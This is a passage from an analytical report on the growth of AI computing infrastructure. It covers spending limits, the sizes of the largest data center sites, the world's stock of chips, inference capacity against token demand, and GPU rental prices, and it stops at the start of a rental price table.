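The last row is impossible because the economy also has to produce food. The limit could come well before that, because buyers have to raise the money in advance. Storm cites a JPMorgan Chase projection that data centers will need over $1.4 trillion of funding in 2030, more than credit markets could currently supply. That amount is less than double the four companies' spending in 2026.

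Even if AI makes the economy grow faster, as believers in unlimited demand can argue, spending that doubles every year would still overtake world output. If output grew by 10 percent a year, several times its usual rate, this would take about eight years instead of seven.

A better answer is that compute can keep growing after spending levels off, because chips improve. If a dollar bought 40 percent more compute each year, constant spending would buy about twice as much compute every two years. A limit on spending would therefore slow the growth of compute, but it is no reason to expect a crash unless companies have borrowed on the assumption that spending will keep doubling.

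Some optimists already expect slower growth. Nvidia's Colette Kress has suggested AI spending of $3 trillion to $4 trillion a year in 2029 or 2030, which is roughly two doublings from $750 billion over three or four years. That would be 3 or 4 percent of today's world output, so the size of the economy doesn't rule out her forecast.

AI spending can avoid a ceiling only if the economy grows as fast as it does. A claim about where the ceiling lies is easier to refute than the claim that one exists. For example, if spending keeps doubling at least every two years, it will pass 2 percent of world output by 2029, which would disprove a limit at that level.

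## How fast AI clusters have grown

The growth of the largest AI clusters has not slowed so far, as it probably would have if buyers were running out of uses for chips or money to pay for them. In late 2026 the largest AI site had about 15 times the computing power of the largest in September 2024, close to what the trend of those two years would predict. The biggest sites due in 2027 and 2028 fall below that trend, but the known reasons have more to do with power supply and changing estimates than with weaker demand.

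### From 2019 to early 2025

Pilz and colleagues searched company announcements, supercomputer rankings and a database of AI models, and found 501 systems from 2019 to early 2025. They included a system only if it started running with at least 1 percent of the performance of the leading AI system at the time. They calculated growth rates from the 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten most powerful at launch.

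The performance of these leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months. The number of chips per system and the performance per chip each grew 1.6-fold a year, which multiply to about 2.5. In January 2019 the system with the most chips was Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, with 27,648. By March 2025 Colossus, with 200,000 chips, had more than 50 times Summit's performance.

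Each year over the same period, the hardware cost of a leading system grew 1.9-fold and its power needs doubled. Performance grew 2.5-fold a year, so a dollar bought about 1.3 times as much performance as the year before. With flat budgets, the performance of leading systems would have grown by only about a third a year, and buyers got the rest by spending more. Companies did most of that spending. Their share of the computing power in the dataset rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025.

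The dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI computing power. Missing small systems doesn't affect the trend among the largest clusters, but missing a very large one would. Pilz and colleagues found only about half of the systems behind the 25 largest known training runs, and Google's clusters are especially hard to find because Google says little about them. If the gaps stayed similar from year to year, the growth rate is more reliable than the cluster sizes. Several machines from 2017 and 2018 lie well above the later trend, so starting the analysis with them would probably have produced a slower growth rate.

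### The record since September 2024

Epoch AI now tracks the largest sites mainly through satellite images, permits and company statements. According to its *Methodology*, researchers often count the cooling units around a building, estimate how much electricity the computers inside can use, and then work out how many chips of the likely type that electricity would run. Estimates for the two Colossus sites are firmer because SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, has disclosed their chip numbers.

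| Date | Largest known site | H100-equivalents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 (SpaceXAI) | 100,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 300,000 |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 370,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 470,000 |
| February 2026 | Prometheus (Meta) | 490,000 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 690,000 |
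| May 2026 | Prometheus | 760,000 |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1,112,000 |
| Late 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 |

The records up to May come from a June 2026 analysis by Epoch AI. Between September 2024 and May 2026, the record rose 7.6-fold in just under 21 months, which is equivalent to doubling about every seven months, or growing 3.3-fold a year. Epoch AI got the same rate by fitting a line to all the records up to that point. When its researchers randomly varied the data to imitate errors in sizes and dates, most of the results fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year.

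Prometheus may not have held the record in May. In October, Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* put the site at 536,000 H100-equivalents, fewer than New Carlisle had in March, though the newest figure is back up to 770,000. The doubling time doesn't depend on Prometheus, because Colossus 2 also gives seven months. Epoch AI now puts Colossus 2 at 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, 14.75 times the September 2024 record after about 27 months.

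### How much of the growth is better chips

A site can gain computing power by using more electricity or by getting more computing out of each watt. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The yearly gain in compute per watt follows from the two doubling times:

- compute: 2^(12/7) ≈ 3.3 times a year
- power: 2^(12/10) ≈ 2.3 times a year
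- compute per watt: 3.3 ÷ 2.3 ≈ 1.4 times a year

This agrees with Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, which gives an improvement of roughly 40 percent a year for AI hardware in general. The agreement is partly luck, because the site with the most power isn't always the one with the most compute. In early November 2026, Amazon's New Carlisle site had the most power, at 1,037 megawatts, but fewer H100-equivalents than Colossus 2, which had 946 megawatts. Amazon fills its sites with its own Trainium chips, while Colossus 2 runs on newer Nvidia chips that provide about 50 percent more compute per megawatt.

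Efficiency gains alone would have doubled the record about every two years. Companies still had to obtain 2.3 times as much power each year for their largest site, along with the chips to use it.

### Whether growth pauses in 2027

In June 2026, Epoch AI also listed the sites that could take the record next. It expected Colossus 2 to reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July, and no other site to be much larger until the second half of 2027. After that, Google's Goodnight site, QTS Cedar Rapids in Iowa and Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana would bring the record back towards the trend. Several of these projections have since changed.

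| Site | Projection in June 2026 | Newest estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Colossus 2 | 1.1 million in July 2026 | 1.1 million in June 2026, 1.5 million in late 2026 |
| New Carlisle | 820,000 in June 2026 | 818,000 in October 2026 |
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 1.0 million in November 2026 | 1.0 million in November 2026 |
| QTS Cedar Rapids | 990,000 in November 2026, 3.5 million in November 2027 | 510,000 at the end of 2026, 2.3 million in November 2027 |
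| Fairwater Wisconsin (Microsoft) | 890,000 in February 2027 | 890,000 in February 2027, 4.5 million in May 2028 |
| Hyperion | 3.7 million in January 2028 | 2.8 million at the end of 2028, 5.2 million at the end of 2029 |

The expected lull has not begun, because SpaceXAI kept enlarging Colossus 2. Epoch AI's trend line would put the record at about 1.45 million at the start of December 2026, and Colossus 2 is slightly above that. The June list included no further expansion of Colossus 2, but by August Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* projected 1.8 million for early 2027. So part of the apparent pause came from incomplete data.

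The gap between the trend and current projections is larger at later dates. On trend, the record would reach about 4.6 million in November 2027, twice the current projection for Cedar Rapids, and about 8 million in May 2028, when Fairwater Wisconsin should have 4.5 million. If no larger site appears, the record will grow from 1.5 million to 4.5 million in 17 months, or about 2.2 times a year, which is slower than its growth since 2024.

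Meta's Hyperion site is clearly delayed. Satellite images from September 2026 show three buildings complete and several more nearly complete, but Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* ties the opening to gas turbines that the local utility expects to have running at the end of 2028. The rest of the site depends on another gas plant in 2029. Meta still seems to want the chips, and the estimate for the finished site is now higher than the 3.7 million estimated in June.

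The projection for Cedar Rapids depends partly on assumptions about its chips. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* shows it falling from 3.7 million to 2.3 million on a single day in October 2026, when Epoch AI named Meta as the likely owner of the chips and assumed that much of the site would use Nvidia's B300, an older chip than the Rubin it had assumed before. The project also shows some sign of delay. The first three buildings looked finished in late October, but Epoch AI's *QTS Cedar Rapids* did not yet count them as running, because the many vehicles parked outside suggested that workers were still preparing the equipment.

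Microsoft has expanded its plans for its Fairwater site in Wisconsin. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* reports that by May 2026 builders had replaced the groundwork for the original second phase with groundwork for nine buildings. In Abilene, OpenAI dropped a plan to expand to 2.1 gigawatts and chose to put that capacity elsewhere. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* reports that Microsoft then took the neighbouring 900-megawatt site. The cancellation is therefore weak evidence of falling demand.

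The dates in the table are also uncertain. The Abilene step appears in the changelog on the exact day Epoch AI had projected in June, so the database may have counted the new chips only because their expected date had arrived. Epoch AI also notes that some companies call a site operational when it first draws power and others when the first cluster comes online. A slip of a month or two between versions may therefore not reflect a real delay.

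Epoch AI's database covers about 46 percent of the world's AI compute as of December 2026, so it could be missing a larger site, possibly one outside the United States, although its researchers look for the biggest sites first. Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has only about 7 percent of the capacity that Colossus 2 had in early November, so if China has a rival to Colossus 2, it is not one of the known sites. The list for 2028 is almost certainly incomplete, because Epoch AI includes a planned site only once construction has started, and companies can go from empty land to a running data center in under two years.

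Because of the same delay, construction responds late to changes in demand. Companies decided in 2025 or early 2026 to build what opens in 2027. If demand weakened today, satellite images would first show it perhaps a year from now, as halted earthworks and empty halls. The evidence suggests that power delays and incomplete data explain the 2027 gap, but it can't rule out a slowdown that began recently.

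### Training across several sites

The size of the largest site is not a reliable measure of the largest possible training run, because developers can split a run across several sites. In the simplest arrangement, each site trains a full copy of the model on different data. The sites then exchange and average their changes to the model, and continue from the same updated copy.

Training one model across several sites is difficult because the sites have to exchange so much data. For a model with one trillion parameters, or adjustable numbers, one set of changes takes up 2 trillion bytes at two bytes per parameter. Sending it over a link that carries 1 trillion bits a second takes 16 seconds. If each training step involves 20 seconds of computing and the chips then have to wait for the data, they lose almost half their time. A link ten times as fast cuts the wait to 1.6 seconds. The sites can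 also exchange changes only once every 50 steps, which reduces the average wait on the original link to about a third of a second per step. However, the copies of the model diverge between exchanges, which can make training less effective.

In June 2026, Epoch AI described training across networked campuses as uncommon and said that developers had demonstrated it only at scales below those of the largest runs. Microsoft is building for this kind of training, and Data Center Frontier's *Inside Microsoft’s Global AI Infrastructure* presents its Fairwater sites as a blueprint for distributed supercomputing. Together, the Atlanta and Wisconsin sites have about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, more than any single site except Colossus 2. If Microsoft can use them as one cluster, it would be the second-largest in the world, and figures for single sites would not include it.

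Even "one site" is a loose term. As a rule of thumb, Epoch AI counts buildings with the same operator as one site if they are less than 10 kilometres apart, whether or not a network connects them. Meta's Prometheus combines weatherproof tents, rented space and ordinary data center buildings. A company may also divide a large site among many jobs and users, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. SpaceXAI shares Colossus 2 with Anthropic and the coding company Cursor.

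As more developers learn to train models across multiple sites, they will have less reason to wait a long time for gigawatts of power at one site. The size of the largest single site could then level off while total demand for chips kept rising.

### The largest training runs

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest training run it knows of, for SpaceXAI's Grok 4 (released in July 2025), used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP (arithmetic operations). Larger runs have probably taken place since then, but leading developers rarely disclose how much compute they use.

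Colossus 2 now has 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, which can perform about 2.9 × 10^21 operations a second at peak speed. A training run that averaged 30 percent of that speed for 90 days would total nearly 7 × 10^27 FLOP, almost 14 times the compute used to train Grok 4. If the largest runs have kept growing fivefold a year since Grok 4, the largest would now need about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, which would take the whole site roughly two months at the same 30 percent.

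The largest training runs are growing fivefold a year, faster than the largest sites, which are growing 3.3-fold. Developers have made up part of the difference by calculating with shorter numbers, moving from 32-bit arithmetic to 16-bit and partly to 8-bit, which lets a chip do more operations a second. They can also train for longer, but if longer runs had to cover the whole difference, each year's largest run would last about 1.5 times as long as the previous year's, and a 90-day run would stretch to ten months within three years. By then a rival might have released a better model. Eventually the largest runs will have to grow more slowly or spread over several sites.

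### The world's stock of chips

The total number of AI chips sold is a better guide to demand than the size of the largest site. If that total grew 2.6-fold in 2026, from roughly 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, Colossus 2 would hold less than 3 percent of it.

According to Epoch AI, the world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Epoch AI estimates that growth in the amount added each quarter has slowed from about sixfold a year in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, to about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

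The two rates are compatible because the stock is the sum of all past additions. Suppose makers add 1 unit in the first year, 6 in the second, and then 2.5 times as many each year as the year before, which gives 15, 37.5 and about 94.

| Year | Added | Total stock | Growth of the stock |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| 2 | 6 | 7 | 7.0 times |
| 3 | 15 | 22 | 3.1 times |
| 4 | 37.5 | 59.5 | 2.7 times |
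| 5 | 93.75 | 153.25 | 2.6 times |

The stock keeps growing faster than additions for a while because of the early surge, and then its growth settles towards 2.5-fold. Growth in the real stock seems to be settling in much the same way. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported in November 2026 that the stock had grown 2.6-fold over the latest year. Extending the 3.3-fold average into 2027 will probably overestimate growth, unless additions speed up again.

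Growth in chip purchases slowed between 2023 and 2024 and has been fairly steady since. The sixfold surge in 2023 started from a small base, and no industry could have kept up that rate for long. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant. It may also reflect a lull while Nvidia moved to its Rubin chips, which had not yet contributed to its sales by July 2026. Meanwhile, Google's supply was accelerating. Broadcom, which makes TPUs for Google, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the second quarter and more than the total in Colossus 2.

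Agents also need fast memory and fast connections between chips, which H100-equivalents don't measure. Using an index that includes them, Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the same year that arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold.

### How earlier forecasts have done

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in the essay *Situational Awareness* that the largest training cluster would grow tenfold every two years, from about 100,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 1 million in 2026 and 10 million in 2028. He expected the 2026 cluster to need about 1 gigawatt and cost tens of billions of dollars. Colossus 2 has 1.5 million H100-equivalents and 1.2 gigawatts of computing equipment, and would cost about $47 billion at Epoch AI's usual cost per gigawatt. The 2026 forecast was therefore about right on power and cost and a little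 low on size. The 2028 forecast, a 10-gigawatt cluster, looks too high. Fairwater Wisconsin, the largest known site due by the middle of that year, should have 2.3 gigawatts and less than half the forecast compute, though linking sites could close some of the gap.

*AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress that many readers thought extreme, came with a forecast of the world's stock of AI chips. It started from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 and assumed growth of 2.25 times a year, to about 100 million in December 2027. That implies 19 million at the end of 2025, slightly below the 20 million in Epoch AI's count of chips sold. For the end of 2026 it implies about 43 million, compared with 52 million if the stock grows 2.6-fold from Epoch AI's figure.

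Epoch AI's projections have a mixed record. In November 2025, its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that Colossus 2 would have 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026. That was nearly exact, and closer than the 1.1 million on the June 2026 list. Epoch AI also projected 5 million each for Hyperion and Fairwater. Those sizes still look about right, but Hyperion won't reach its full size until the end of 2029.

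Pilz and colleagues made the longest forecast, extending their trends to June 2030. The leading system would then have 2 million chips, hardware worth $200 billion, a power need of 9 gigawatts and 100 times the performance of Colossus. It is too early to judge the 2030 figures, but the growth predicted up to now can be checked by starting from Colossus in March 2025 and applying their growth rates.

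| Measure | Expected by December 2026 | Colossus 2 in late 2026 | Forecast for June 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H100-equivalents | 960,000 | 1,475,000 | 20 million |
| Chips | 450,000 | about 580,000 | 2 million |
| Power | 1 GW | 1.2 GW for computing equipment alone | 9 GW |
| Hardware cost | $21 billion | about $32 billion | $200 billion |

The chip count assumes that SpaceXAI's latest additions are similar to the 440,000 chips it had installed by June, and the cost uses Epoch AI's average of $26 billion per gigawatt for servers and networks. Colossus 2 is ahead of the path on every measure. To reach 20 million H100-equivalents by June 2030, the record now has to grow only 2.1-fold a year. Supplying the power is harder, because the largest site would have to triple its power in the two years after 2028, when Fairwater Wisconsin would need about 3 gigawatts, including cooling. Power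 has grown faster than that since 2024, but tripling it would mean finding 6 more gigawatts for a single site.

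## Whether use of AI is outgrowing the chips that serve it

Companies can buy chips before they have customers for them, so growing clusters don't prove that use is growing as fast. A more direct test is to compare the number of tokens the world's chips could produce with the number users want. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) made this comparison in May and found demand growing about tenfold a year and capacity only 3.4-fold, which would soon lead to a shortage. The timing depends on the length of requests and the size of the models. Google's figures since May show slower growth in use.

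### How a rack of chips serves many users

Epoch AI imagined that all the GB200 and GB300 chips Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025 were running one model, Kimi K2.6. These 3.4 million chips had about 40 percent of the world's AI computing power, and Epoch AI assumed for its estimate that they all worked in racks of 72. Kimi K2.6 is an openly available model with 1 trillion parameters, and it uses 32 billion of them for each token. In the base case, each request has 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 tokens of output.

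The model processes the whole input at once. A GB200 rack takes just under a millisecond to load the model's parameters from memory, then uses them on all 8,000 tokens. The arithmetic takes about a millisecond per request, so it limits the speed when there are more than a few requests.

But the chips have to write the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. They load the parameters again for every new token, which takes a total of 868 milliseconds for an answer of 1,000 tokens. A rack serving a single user would spend nearly all of that time moving data, with its arithmetic circuits idle.

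Providers therefore serve users in batches. Once the rack has loaded the parameters, it can write the next token for everyone in the batch, so all the users share the 868 milliseconds. They can't share the intermediate results that the model stores for each request, and reading those takes another half a millisecond per user. The rack can also read the next batch's input while it writes the current batch's answers. A batch of B users then takes whichever of these two times is longer:

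- arithmetic: 1.5 × B milliseconds
- memory: 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds

| Users in the batch | Arithmetic | Memory | Output tokens per second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.5 ms | 870 ms | 1,150 |
| 100 | 150 ms | 919 ms | 109,000 |
| 870 | 1,305 ms | 1,304 ms | 667,000 |
| 2,000 | 3,000 ms | 1,869 ms | 667,000 |

Batching more users together produces more tokens per second, up to about 870 users. Beyond that, arithmetic speed is the limit, and adding users only makes everyone wait longer. With 25,000 tokens of input, the batch reaches this limit at about 130 users, because arithmetic grows faster than memory traffic as requests get longer.

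Epoch AI's full model includes another common technique, in which a small model drafts several tokens ahead and the large one checks them in a single pass. In theory, a GB200 rack then produces a little over 600,000 tokens a second, but real racks are slower. Epoch AI compared its formulas with 111 runs of a closely related model, Kimi K2.5, in a SemiAnalysis benchmark. The formulas best matched the results with chips at 65 percent of their specified arithmetic speed and 30 percent of their specified memory speed, and a delay of 5 milliseconds per token. This correction lowers the estimate to 400,000 tokens a second, which is partly an extrapolation because the largest test runs used much less hardware than a full rack.

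The next table gives the combined results for all the racks. Each output token comes with 8, 25 or 128 tokens of input, so the last column can be calculated from the other two.

| Input per request | Output tokens per second | Input and output together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 180 billion |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 156 billion |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 65 billion |

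The shortest length is close to the average request on OpenRouter, and 25,000 tokens is typical of coding agents. Long coding sessions can exceed 128,000 tokens.

These totals count only Blackwell chips, which provide 40 percent of the world's AI computing power, and assume that all of them serve users rather than training or research. The first error understates capacity and the second overstates it, so they roughly cancel. If half of all compute serves users, as at OpenAI, and other chips serve them as efficiently as Blackwell chips do, actual capacity is 0.5 ÷ 0.4 = 1.25 times the estimate. The true multiple is probably lower, because older chips are less efficient and Epoch AI found that many chips sold by the end of 2025 were not yet running.

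### How many tokens users want

Google processed over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month in May 2026, according to its chief executive in *I/O 2026* (Pichai, 2026). That is about 1.2 billion a second, very likely including input tokens. Epoch AI cites an estimate from the research firm Exponential View of 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter worldwide, or about 5 billion a second.

Capacity for input and output together was 13 to 36 times that world total, depending on the length of requests. The margin looked much smaller in Epoch AI's comparison because it set the world total, which included input, against capacity for output alone. Recorded use therefore gave no sign of a shortage, at least if a model like Kimi K2.6 could do the work.

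Epoch AI then estimated how many tokens software engineers would use if those who work with AI daily all used it as heavily as staff at Meta and Apple. Meta's 85,000 employees used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, according to *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026). That is about 24 million tokens per employee per day, or roughly 1 million output tokens if input was 25 times as large as output. Some Apple staff could reportedly spend $300 a day, enough to buy 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6.

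The world has about 30 million software engineers, and 47 percent of developers in a 2025 survey used AI every day, which would make about 14 million daily users. They would want about 200 million output tokens a second at Meta's rate and about 4 billion at Apple's.

The higher figure is hard to accept as an estimate of demand at current prices. If 14 million engineers each spent $300 a day, the total would be about $1.5 trillion a year. Exponential View expects the whole generative AI industry to earn $175 billion in 2026, according to a summary of *The State of the AI Economy*.

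### When demand would overtake capacity

If demand grows tenfold a year and capacity 3.4-fold, demand gains on capacity by a factor of 10 ÷ 3.4, or about 2.9, each year. The time until they meet is

years = ln(capacity ÷ demand) ÷ ln(2.9)

If demand is 4 billion output tokens a second and capacity is 6 billion, demand catches up with capacity in between four and five months. If demand is 200 million and capacity is 20 billion, it takes a little over four years. Counted from Epoch AI's publication, the shortage would begin in October 2026 in the first case and in the second half of 2030 in the second.

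Longer requests seem to bring forward the date when demand exceeds capacity, because capacity falls to 500 million output tokens a second when each request has 128,000 tokens of input. Epoch AI says today's Blackwell chips would struggle to serve all the potential demand for coding agents at that length. But request length also changes the demand estimate, because Meta's 60 trillion tokens include input. If input was 128 times as large as output, each employee received only about 180,000 output tokens a day. At that rate, all 14 million engineers would use about 30 million output tokens a second, far below capacity.

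The Apple figure falls less. If millions of engineers each spent $300 a day on long requests at Kimi's prices, they would still demand about 1.1 billion output tokens a second, twice the capacity. The shortage for requests of this length therefore depends on that many engineers having $300 a day to spend.

Serving a larger model also reduces capacity. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 costs 7.5 times as much per output token as Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI guesses that half of OpenAI's price is margin, while Kimi's developer sells close to cost, so GPT-5.5 would cost nearly four times as much to run. If cost is proportional to chip time, capacity at 25,000 tokens of input falls from 6 billion tokens a second to 1.6 billion. Here too, demand in tokens would shrink, because a fixed budget buys fewer tokens from a more expensive model. Epoch AI estimates that $300 buys about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7,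 a fifth of what it buys from Kimi. At that rate, the engineers would want about 800 million tokens a second, half the capacity for a GPT-5.5-sized model.

### Why token counts are a poor measure of demand

Token counts include the input that agents reread from storage, which takes much less computing than new input. Epoch AI's model treats every request as new. If the rack in the example had to process only a tenth of the input, the arithmetic for each request would take 0.6 milliseconds instead of 1.5, and a large enough batch could yield 2.5 times as many output tokens. The gain would be smaller in practice because, as SemiAnalysis points out, long conversations fill the chips' fast memory, so providers have to move stored results to slower memory or disks and back.

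Google's total also includes text that users didn't request, such as AI Overviews, the summaries above ordinary search results. These have over 2.5 billion monthly users, according to Pichai. The summaries use chips, but searchers don't pay for them, so their number is weak evidence of what people would pay. Google could also switch them to a smaller model if chips became too scarce.

Some companies have rewarded employees simply for using tokens. At Meta, a leaderboard built by an employee gave heavy users titles such as "Token Legend", and some staff kept agents running for hours to raise their totals, as Munis reports. The top user used 281 billion tokens, about 400 times the average. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, one developer described the top users' work as throwaway and wasteful. *The Pulse* puts the list price of Meta's tokens for the month at $900 million, though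 Meta probably got a discount. The leaderboard came down two days after the press reported on it.

Amazon told employees that token use would not count in performance reviews, but several believed managers watched it anyway, according to Fortune (2026). At Apple, teams that used far less than their budget were reportedly more likely to be refused replacements for departing staff. This report is also weak evidence, but for a different reason. Saleem, in *Apple Is Now Penalizing Its Internal Teams That Don't Use Enough AI*, describes it as an anecdote about global sourcing teams, not software engineers.

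Anthropic's documentation gives a more ordinary level of use, an average of $150 to $250 a month per developer for its coding agent, Claude Code (cited in Huang, Brookhart and Patel, 2026, *TokenBudgeting*). If all 14 million engineers spent $200 a month, they would use only about 90 million output tokens a second even at Kimi's low prices, which is less than half of Epoch AI's lowest estimate.

Employers began to limit spending on AI in the first half of 2026. Uber used up its annual budget for coding agents in four months, then limited each employee to $1,500 a month. Willison (2026) assumes that the limit applies to each tool separately, in which case an engineer with two tools could spend the equivalent of about 11 percent of Uber's median engineering pay. Some Tesla engineers were using thousands of dollars' worth of tokens a week before the company limited employees to $200 a week,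 according to Kay in *Tesla Caps Employee AI Spend at $200 per Week After Adoption Push*.

These caps mean that some employers don't expect further use to be worth its cost, so they limit demand. Anthropic's lower usage quotas at peak hours, by contrast, are evidence that customers want more than the company can serve.

Huang and colleagues spoke to more than 50 companies and found that most employees at many of them don't come close to their caps. The bigger limit may be that most companies barely use AI. Among customers of Ramp, which tracks business spending, the median company spent $136 per employee per year on AI, compared with about $7,300 at the 90th percentile and almost $90,000 at the 99th. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that growth is far from over. It could equally mean that most companies have little work for AI that is worth the price.

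### Newer figures for use and capacity

The number of tokens Google processes each month grew sevenfold in the year to May 2026, but growth slowed after October. Tunguz's *Is Token Consumption Growth Slowing Down?* gives monthly totals of 480 trillion in May 2025, 980 trillion in July and 1,300 trillion in October. From October to May the total rose about 2.5-fold, equivalent to 4.7-fold a year.

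A better measure of paid demand is the number of tokens that outside developers and companies process through Google's APIs. Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025) put it at 7 billion a minute. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says* (Rijo, 2026) put it at nearly 32 billion a year later, about 4.6 times as many. The latest quarterly rise was 40 percent, which would compound to 3.8-fold growth if it continued for a year.

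Google may not be typical. OpenRouter handled just over 1 trillion tokens a day in late 2025, according to *State of AI*, and 164 trillion a week in October 2026, more than 20 times as many. OpenRouter is a much smaller business than Google, so some of that growth may have come from customers switching from other services. Exponential View's estimate of worldwide use has also risen, from about 13 quadrillion tokens a month (the figure Epoch AI used) to over 30 quadrillion in *The State of the AI Economy*. Even the higher estimate is only about 11 billion tokens a second, a sixth of the Blackwell chips' estimated capacity for the longest requests.

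AI developers' own staff are a special case, because they don't pay for what they use. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the list-price value of the tokens used by OpenAI researchers' coding agents has recently been doubling about every month. At that rate, use would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, and the supply of chips could not keep up. Inside Google, use of AI developer tools rose from half a trillion tokens a day in March 2026 to over 3 trillion in May.

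Capacity for agents has grown faster than Epoch AI assumed in May. The 4.6-fold yearly increase in Epoch AI's November index matches the growth in tokens processed through Google's interfaces. For short requests in large batches, the 2.6-fold growth in arithmetic capacity matters more. The table shows how much the choice of growth rates changes the two dates.

| Yearly growth of demand | Yearly growth of capacity | 4 billion against 6 billion | 200 million against 20 billion |
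| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10-fold | 3.4-fold | 4.5 months | 4.3 years |
| 7-fold | 3.4-fold | 7 months | 6.4 years |
| 4.6-fold | 2.6-fold | 9 months | 8 years |
| 4.6-fold | 4.6-fold | never | never |

Falling prices also account for some of the growth in use. Exponential View finds that each 10 percent cut in token prices raises use by 12 to 18 percent. Zhang and colleagues found that prices fall by about 70 percent a year, which is equivalent to roughly eleven such cuts in a row, so lower prices alone would raise use about 3.7- to 6.6-fold a year. A tenfold increase in use would then include only 1.5- to 2.7-fold growth at constant prices, less than the growth of capacity. This calculation probably overstates the effect of prices, because many customers move to better models instead of paying less for the old ones. Even so, it makes tenfold growth a doubtful estimate of how fast demand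 would grow if a shortage stopped prices from falling.

### The 2024 forecast that saw no shortage

Azhar, Candelon and colleagues (2024) concluded in *GenAI's Impact on Computing Power* that there would be no structural scarcity of computing power. Their forecast, made jointly by Exponential View and the think tank of the consultancy BCG, was that generative AI would use about 34 percent of the world's data center capacity for AI in 2028, even under demand assumptions they considered bullish.

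They assumed that 30 percent of large companies and 20 percent of smaller ones would use generative AI substantially by 2028. Each employee at these companies would have one agent, which would use about 500,000 tokens a day in 2025 and 2 million in 2028. They took this growth rate, 60 percent a year, from mobile data traffic.

In early 2026, Meta's employees were already using 12 times the amount forecast for 2028, while the median Ramp customer was probably using less than forecast. At the $0.99 per million tokens that Nishball and colleagues pay on average, $136 a year buys about 380,000 tokens a day, compared with a forecast of 800,000 for 2026. The forecast was therefore furthest off for the heaviest users, who Huang and colleagues estimate bring in most of AI developers' revenue.

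The forecast overestimated the size of models, however. Azhar and colleagues expected agents in 2028 to use about 3 trillion parameters per token, nearly 100 times as many as Kimi K2.6 uses. If Meta's employees had used Kimi for all their tokens, they would have needed an eighth of the computation forecast per employee for 2028. The Claude models they used are probably larger than Kimi, but would have to use about 250 billion parameters per token to require as much computation as forecast.

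Supply has also grown faster than the forecast assumed. Azhar and colleagues expected it to grow by 60 percent a year after 2025, but arithmetic capacity grew by 160 percent in the year to November 2026. Yet that month, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* described demand for AI chips as outstripping supply. The forecast missed the shortage partly because its 34 percent covered only the running of finished models, and AI developers also want chips for training and research.

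The 34 percent figure could still prove right in 2028, but the prediction that computing power would stay plentiful has failed so far. Azhar and colleagues did name some developments that could prove it wrong, including a surge in AI-generated video and a disruption to the chip supply chain. They considered a shortage of electricity the most important.

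## What rental prices and idle chips show

Rents for Nvidia's older chips fell until late 2025 and rose in 2026, even though faster chips kept arriving. The rise is some of the best evidence that customers wanted more compute than they could get. But rents cover only chips that are plugged in, which many of the chips sold in 2026 were not. The newest reports also conflict. In late November 2026, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described "a sudden overhang of supply", but one set of prices from the same weeks mostly rose.

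### Why the rent of an old chip is a good test

A new chip limits what the owner of an old one can charge. Suppose the new chip does 2.5 times as much work per hour and rents for $5 an hour. A customer who can get the new chip should pay no more than $2 an hour for the old one, because the same work costs $2 on the new chip. If the new chip's rent drops to $4, the limit for the old chip drops to $1.60. The old chip's owner will accept that, because the purchase money is already spent and any rent above the cost of power, space and staff is better than none.

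Old chips should therefore get steadily cheaper to rent. Their rents can rise only if new chips also become more expensive to rent, or if some customers can't get new chips at all. Either way, chips are scarce, but the cause could be growing demand or fewer chips coming online than expected.

An old chip can also be better value for some jobs than its speed suggests. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, from September 2026, compares the cost of running gpt-oss-120b, an open model that uses only 5.1 billion parameters per token, on different chips. On fully busy chips, a million output tokens cost $0.12 in rent on an A100, the generation before the H100, and $0.27 on an H100. The two chips cost about the same for a model that uses all its parameters for every token. The A100's lead is uncertain because the comparison mixes different software setups. Still, small, economical models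 probably account for some of the demand for old chips.

### Rents from 2023 to late 2026

The H100 has the longest public record of rental prices. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives the range of one-year contract prices and a composite index of rents across the market, in dollars per GPU-hour.

| Period | One-year contract | Composite index |
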